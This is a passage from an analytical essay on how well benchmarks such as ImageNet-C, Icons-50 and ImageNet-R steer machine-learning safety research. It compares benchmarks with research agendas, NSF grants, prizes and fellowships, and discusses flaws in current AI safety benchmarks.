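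Hardt's examples are a good argument for the efficiency of benchmarks. If the best method on one dataset is usually the best on others, a single dataset can guide thousands of researchers reasonably well. But the examples concern ordinary accuracy, and rankings can change under a distribution shift.

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, compared twelve methods of training networks on ImageNet photographs without labels. They added a simple classifier to each network and tested it on several datasets. DINO had the highest accuracy on ImageNet (75.1%) but came seventh on ImageNet-R (18.9%), which consists of artistic renditions. MoCo came third on ImageNet (74.4%) and first on ImageNet-R (24.4%). But the four weakest methods on ImageNet were also the four weakest on ImageNet-R. ImageNet accuracy was therefore enough to identify the weakest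 methods, but not to predict how the better ones would rank on ImageNet-R.

Hardt thinks rankings are less reliable for language models, partly because nobody knows how much of the test material was in each model's training data. One remedy is to train every model on the same relevant examples before the test. That makes a capability test fairer, but it would defeat the purpose of ImageNet-C, which is to measure how models handle image corruptions they have not trained on.

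Another objection is that scoring systems can eliminate good ideas. In *Position*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out that around 2000, neural networks scored worse on the benchmarks of the time than support vector machines, another kind of classifier. Many researchers abandoned neural networks, which became the basis of modern machine learning once people had more data and faster processors. Lotfi and colleagues want funding and publication routes for work that cannot yet compete on a leaderboard. Their examples suffer from survivorship bias too, since they are all ideas that eventually succeeded. To estimate the net effect of benchmarks, one would also have to count the bad ideas that low scores helped people abandon.

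Lotfi and colleagues also argue that safety is harder to benchmark than capability because people first have to decide what counts as safe. This applies much more to detection, where researchers disagree about what to flag, than to ImageNet-C, where every image has a correct label.

### Icons-50, ImageNet-P and ImageNet-C

Comparing benchmarks made by the same people holds the builders' skill roughly constant. In July 2018 Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C together with Icons-50, a set of 10,000 icons in 50 classes, such as birds and drinks. The icons came from Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies, each with its own style.

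To see how a network handles a new style, a researcher trained it on icons from every company but one, then tested it on that company's icons. A ResNet got 58.3% right when Microsoft's icons were left out of training. It got 97.2% right on new versions of icons in styles it knew, so a shortage of training data could not explain the lower score on Microsoft's icons. In a second test, the ResNet got 57.5% right on new kinds of familiar things, such as ducks when it had learned "bird" from other birds.

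The final version of the paper replaced Icons-50 with ImageNet-P, the test of how often a classifier changes its answer. The three tests compare as follows on some of the builders' own criteria for success:

| | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P | Icons-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with ready-made ImageNet networks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main score | Errors relative to AlexNet | Changed answers relative to AlexNet | Accuracy |
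| A classifier that always gives the same answer | Scores badly | Scores perfectly | Scores badly |
| First result for a small ResNet | 84.7% (lower is better) | 72.8% (lower is better) | 58.3% (higher is better) |

Icons-50 met several of the criteria better than ImageNet-C. It used plain accuracy, which has an obvious floor and ceiling, and left much room for improvement. Hendrycks and Dietterich also showed that progress was possible. Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly varies how much each branch of a network contributes during training, raised one network's accuracy on Microsoft's icons from 51.8% to 76.0%.

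The main weakness of Icons-50 was that every user had to train a new network on icons, a task of little practical importance. This fits the theory that one serious flaw can ruin a benchmark. But nearly every benchmark has some flaw, so the theory could explain almost any failure after the fact. The builders also dropped it within a year, before other researchers had much chance to accept or reject the benchmark.

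ImageNet-P is a fairer comparison because it appeared in the same paper as the final ImageNet-C. This also means that citation counts cannot show which had more influence, but other signs suggest it was ImageNet-C. Google reported scores on both for Noisy Student in 2019, but Meta's 2025 report on DINOv3 included only ImageNet-C. The later benchmarks for video, depth and questions about images also borrowed ImageNet-C's idea of a fixed set of corruptions. ImageNet-P's score was less familiar and needed a second score beside it to be meaningful, which may have discouraged people from using it.

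The most useful comparison is between Icons-50 and ImageNet-R, which both test whether a network recognises familiar objects in a new style. ImageNet-R used ImageNet's classes, so anyone with an ordinary ImageNet network could run it, and its paper became one of the most cited at its conference. It may also have helped that Hendrycks was better known by then and that paintings and toys are more interesting than icons, but the contrast still suggests that convenience made a large difference.

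Skill probably mattered as well. From 2016 to 2022, Hendrycks and his co-authors introduced at least nine tests for shifted or unfamiliar inputs: the detection baseline, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P, Icons-50, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O, ImageNet-R, StreetHazards and Species. Four of them (the baseline, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R) became very widely used. If one benchmark in ten normally catches on, chance would produce four or more successes in nine attempts less than 1% of the time. The attempts were not independent, since each success made the next more likely, but luck alone is still an unlikely explanation. A typical researcher should therefore not expect the same results.

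### Agendas, grants, prizes and training

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" took six people some time to write but required no data. Unlike a benchmark, a research agenda like this can cover problems that nobody yet knows how to measure. But researchers can cite an agenda without changing their work, whereas they have to run a benchmark to get a score.

Grants cost far more than benchmarks and give the funder more control. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million over two years on its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the programme. The call said that fixed test sets give only limited assurance in unprecedented conditions. It listed "reporting unjustified confidence levels out-of-distribution" among the failures that researchers should prevent, which is very close to the concern behind the 2016 baseline.

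NSF required applicants to define safety for their whole system and state the conditions under which it would hold. Larger projects also had to include experiments on an actual system. NSF excluded work that would improve safety mainly by raising ordinary accuracy. Benchmark builders can recommend such rules but cannot enforce them.

NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each. One, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, would develop methods to detect out-of-distribution data. Another would study distribution shift in power systems, a problem much like the power-grid example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". These plans show that the money went to relevant topics, but not what it achieved. Some of the researchers might have done similar work with other funding.

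Prizes are a cheaper way to steer research. SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks, attracted nearly 100 submissions and awarded eight winners a total of $250,000, according to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. However, a prize can reward work that people would have done anyway. One winner, AgentDojo, tests whether AI agents stay useful and secure under attack. Invariant Labs, which helped build it, had released it the year before it won $50,000, and its builders had already presented it at a leading conference.

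Winning a prize also doesn't guarantee that people will use a dataset. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) looked at 204 papers on education data. Researchers had used two winners of the field's dataset prize six times each, and a third only once.

Training researchers is the hardest of these approaches to evaluate, because the results may take a decade to appear and can take any form. The Open Philanthropy fellowship that Hendrycks won supported people rather than specific projects. An acquaintance's advice to go into AI, which cost almost nothing, may have done more, since it came before all of his benchmarks. But his case is as unrepresentative as ImageNet's, and nobody has counted the people who received similar advice and produced little.

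| Approach | Known cost | Visible result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (ImageNet-C) | Two authors' time; total unknown | Thousands of citations, several new methods | Much of the research would probably have happened anyway |
| Agenda ("Concrete Problems in AI Safety") | Six authors' time | Citations in the detection baseline and ODIN papers | Citations may not reflect influence |
| Grants (NSF) | $10.9 million announced | 11 projects | Outcomes unknown |
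| Prize (SafeBench) | $250,000 in prizes | Nearly 100 submissions | Some of the work already existed |
| Training (Open Philanthropy fellowship) | Unknown | Hendrycks's later work, among others | Fellows might have done the same work without it |

The table includes ImageNet-C because it succeeded, whereas the NSF figures cover every project in the announcement. This selection favours ImageNet-C, which looks like the best investment here by cost and visible activity. A fair comparison would set the whole NSF programme against a random sample of new safety benchmarks, most of which would probably have few users.

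In other industries, tests have improved safety most when someone could enforce the results. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, describe how US regulators set standards for cars, monitored braking and handling, and had millions of defective vehicles recalled. The programme saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, according to one official estimate. It was expensive because it required a law and a government agency, but its results can be measured in lives saved rather than citations.

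### The argument for more safety benchmarks

One argument for building more safety benchmarks is that companies and individual researchers will produce too few. Companies have little reason to publish a test that makes their own models look bad. Building a benchmark is risky for junior researchers because most never become popular. If a good one became popular, companies might compete to be safest, and auditors would have something to measure. Researchers in rival countries, such as China and the United States, could compete on the same test without any political agreement.

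Detection researchers were still using Places as a source of unfamiliar images in 2023, when Bitterwolf and colleagues found that most of the pictures they checked showed known objects. This is a counterexample to the claim that bad benchmarks do little harm because few people use them and critics soon expose the rest.

The main problem with safety benchmarks now seems to be their design rather than a shortage of them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for known risks with fixed inputs, such as standard prompts that try to make a model say something harmful. For 79%, the main or only result is a simple pass rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less serious harms.

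Similar pass rates can correspond to very different levels of actual risk. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a language model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. Real users make hate-related requests nearly three times as often as requests about self-harm, so in a million user requests, the model would be expected to give about 11 unsafe answers about self-harm and 69 involving hate.

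Yu and colleagues also report that safety benchmarks rarely cover distribution shift or out-of-distribution detection, though this finding depends partly on which benchmarks they counted. The result is still disappointing for research that began partly as a safety project. Thousands of papers cite the image tests, but few people who now build safety tests for language models seem to have adopted their central idea of testing on unfamiliar inputs.

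New benchmarks may also be less efficient than the old ones because models have become so expensive to run. Weidinger and colleagues note that older language tests took a few hours on a laptop. HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford, cost $38,000 in fees to run once on 30 models in 2022 and also used 20,000 hours of specialised processor time. Fewer outsiders can take part at that price, and broad participation did much to make the early benchmarks effective.

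### Costs to everyone else

A benchmark takes its builders little effort largely because other people develop the methods it tests. Two people produced the 2016 baseline, and by 2023 Zhang and colleagues had about 40 detection methods to compare. If each took one person six months, which is only a guess, the methods took 20 years of labour. On the harder ImageNet tests, the best new scoring formula was about two points better than the baseline. Some of that labour might have gone to better uses, such as catching a classifier's errors in a hospital. A fair measure of efficiency would count this labour, and a popular benchmark with a flawed test would then rate below one that nobody used.

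Benchmarks can also help make AI more capable in general, which some safety researchers want to avoid. ImageNet-C probably had little effect on general capabilities. Larger networks did better on it, but companies already had strong reasons to build them.

The concern is more serious for another of Hendrycks's benchmarks, MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions for language models. Hardt writes that the heads of technology companies quote their models' MMLU scores to shareholders. MMLU may have influenced companies more than any of the image tests, but companies using it were competing mainly on knowledge and reasoning.
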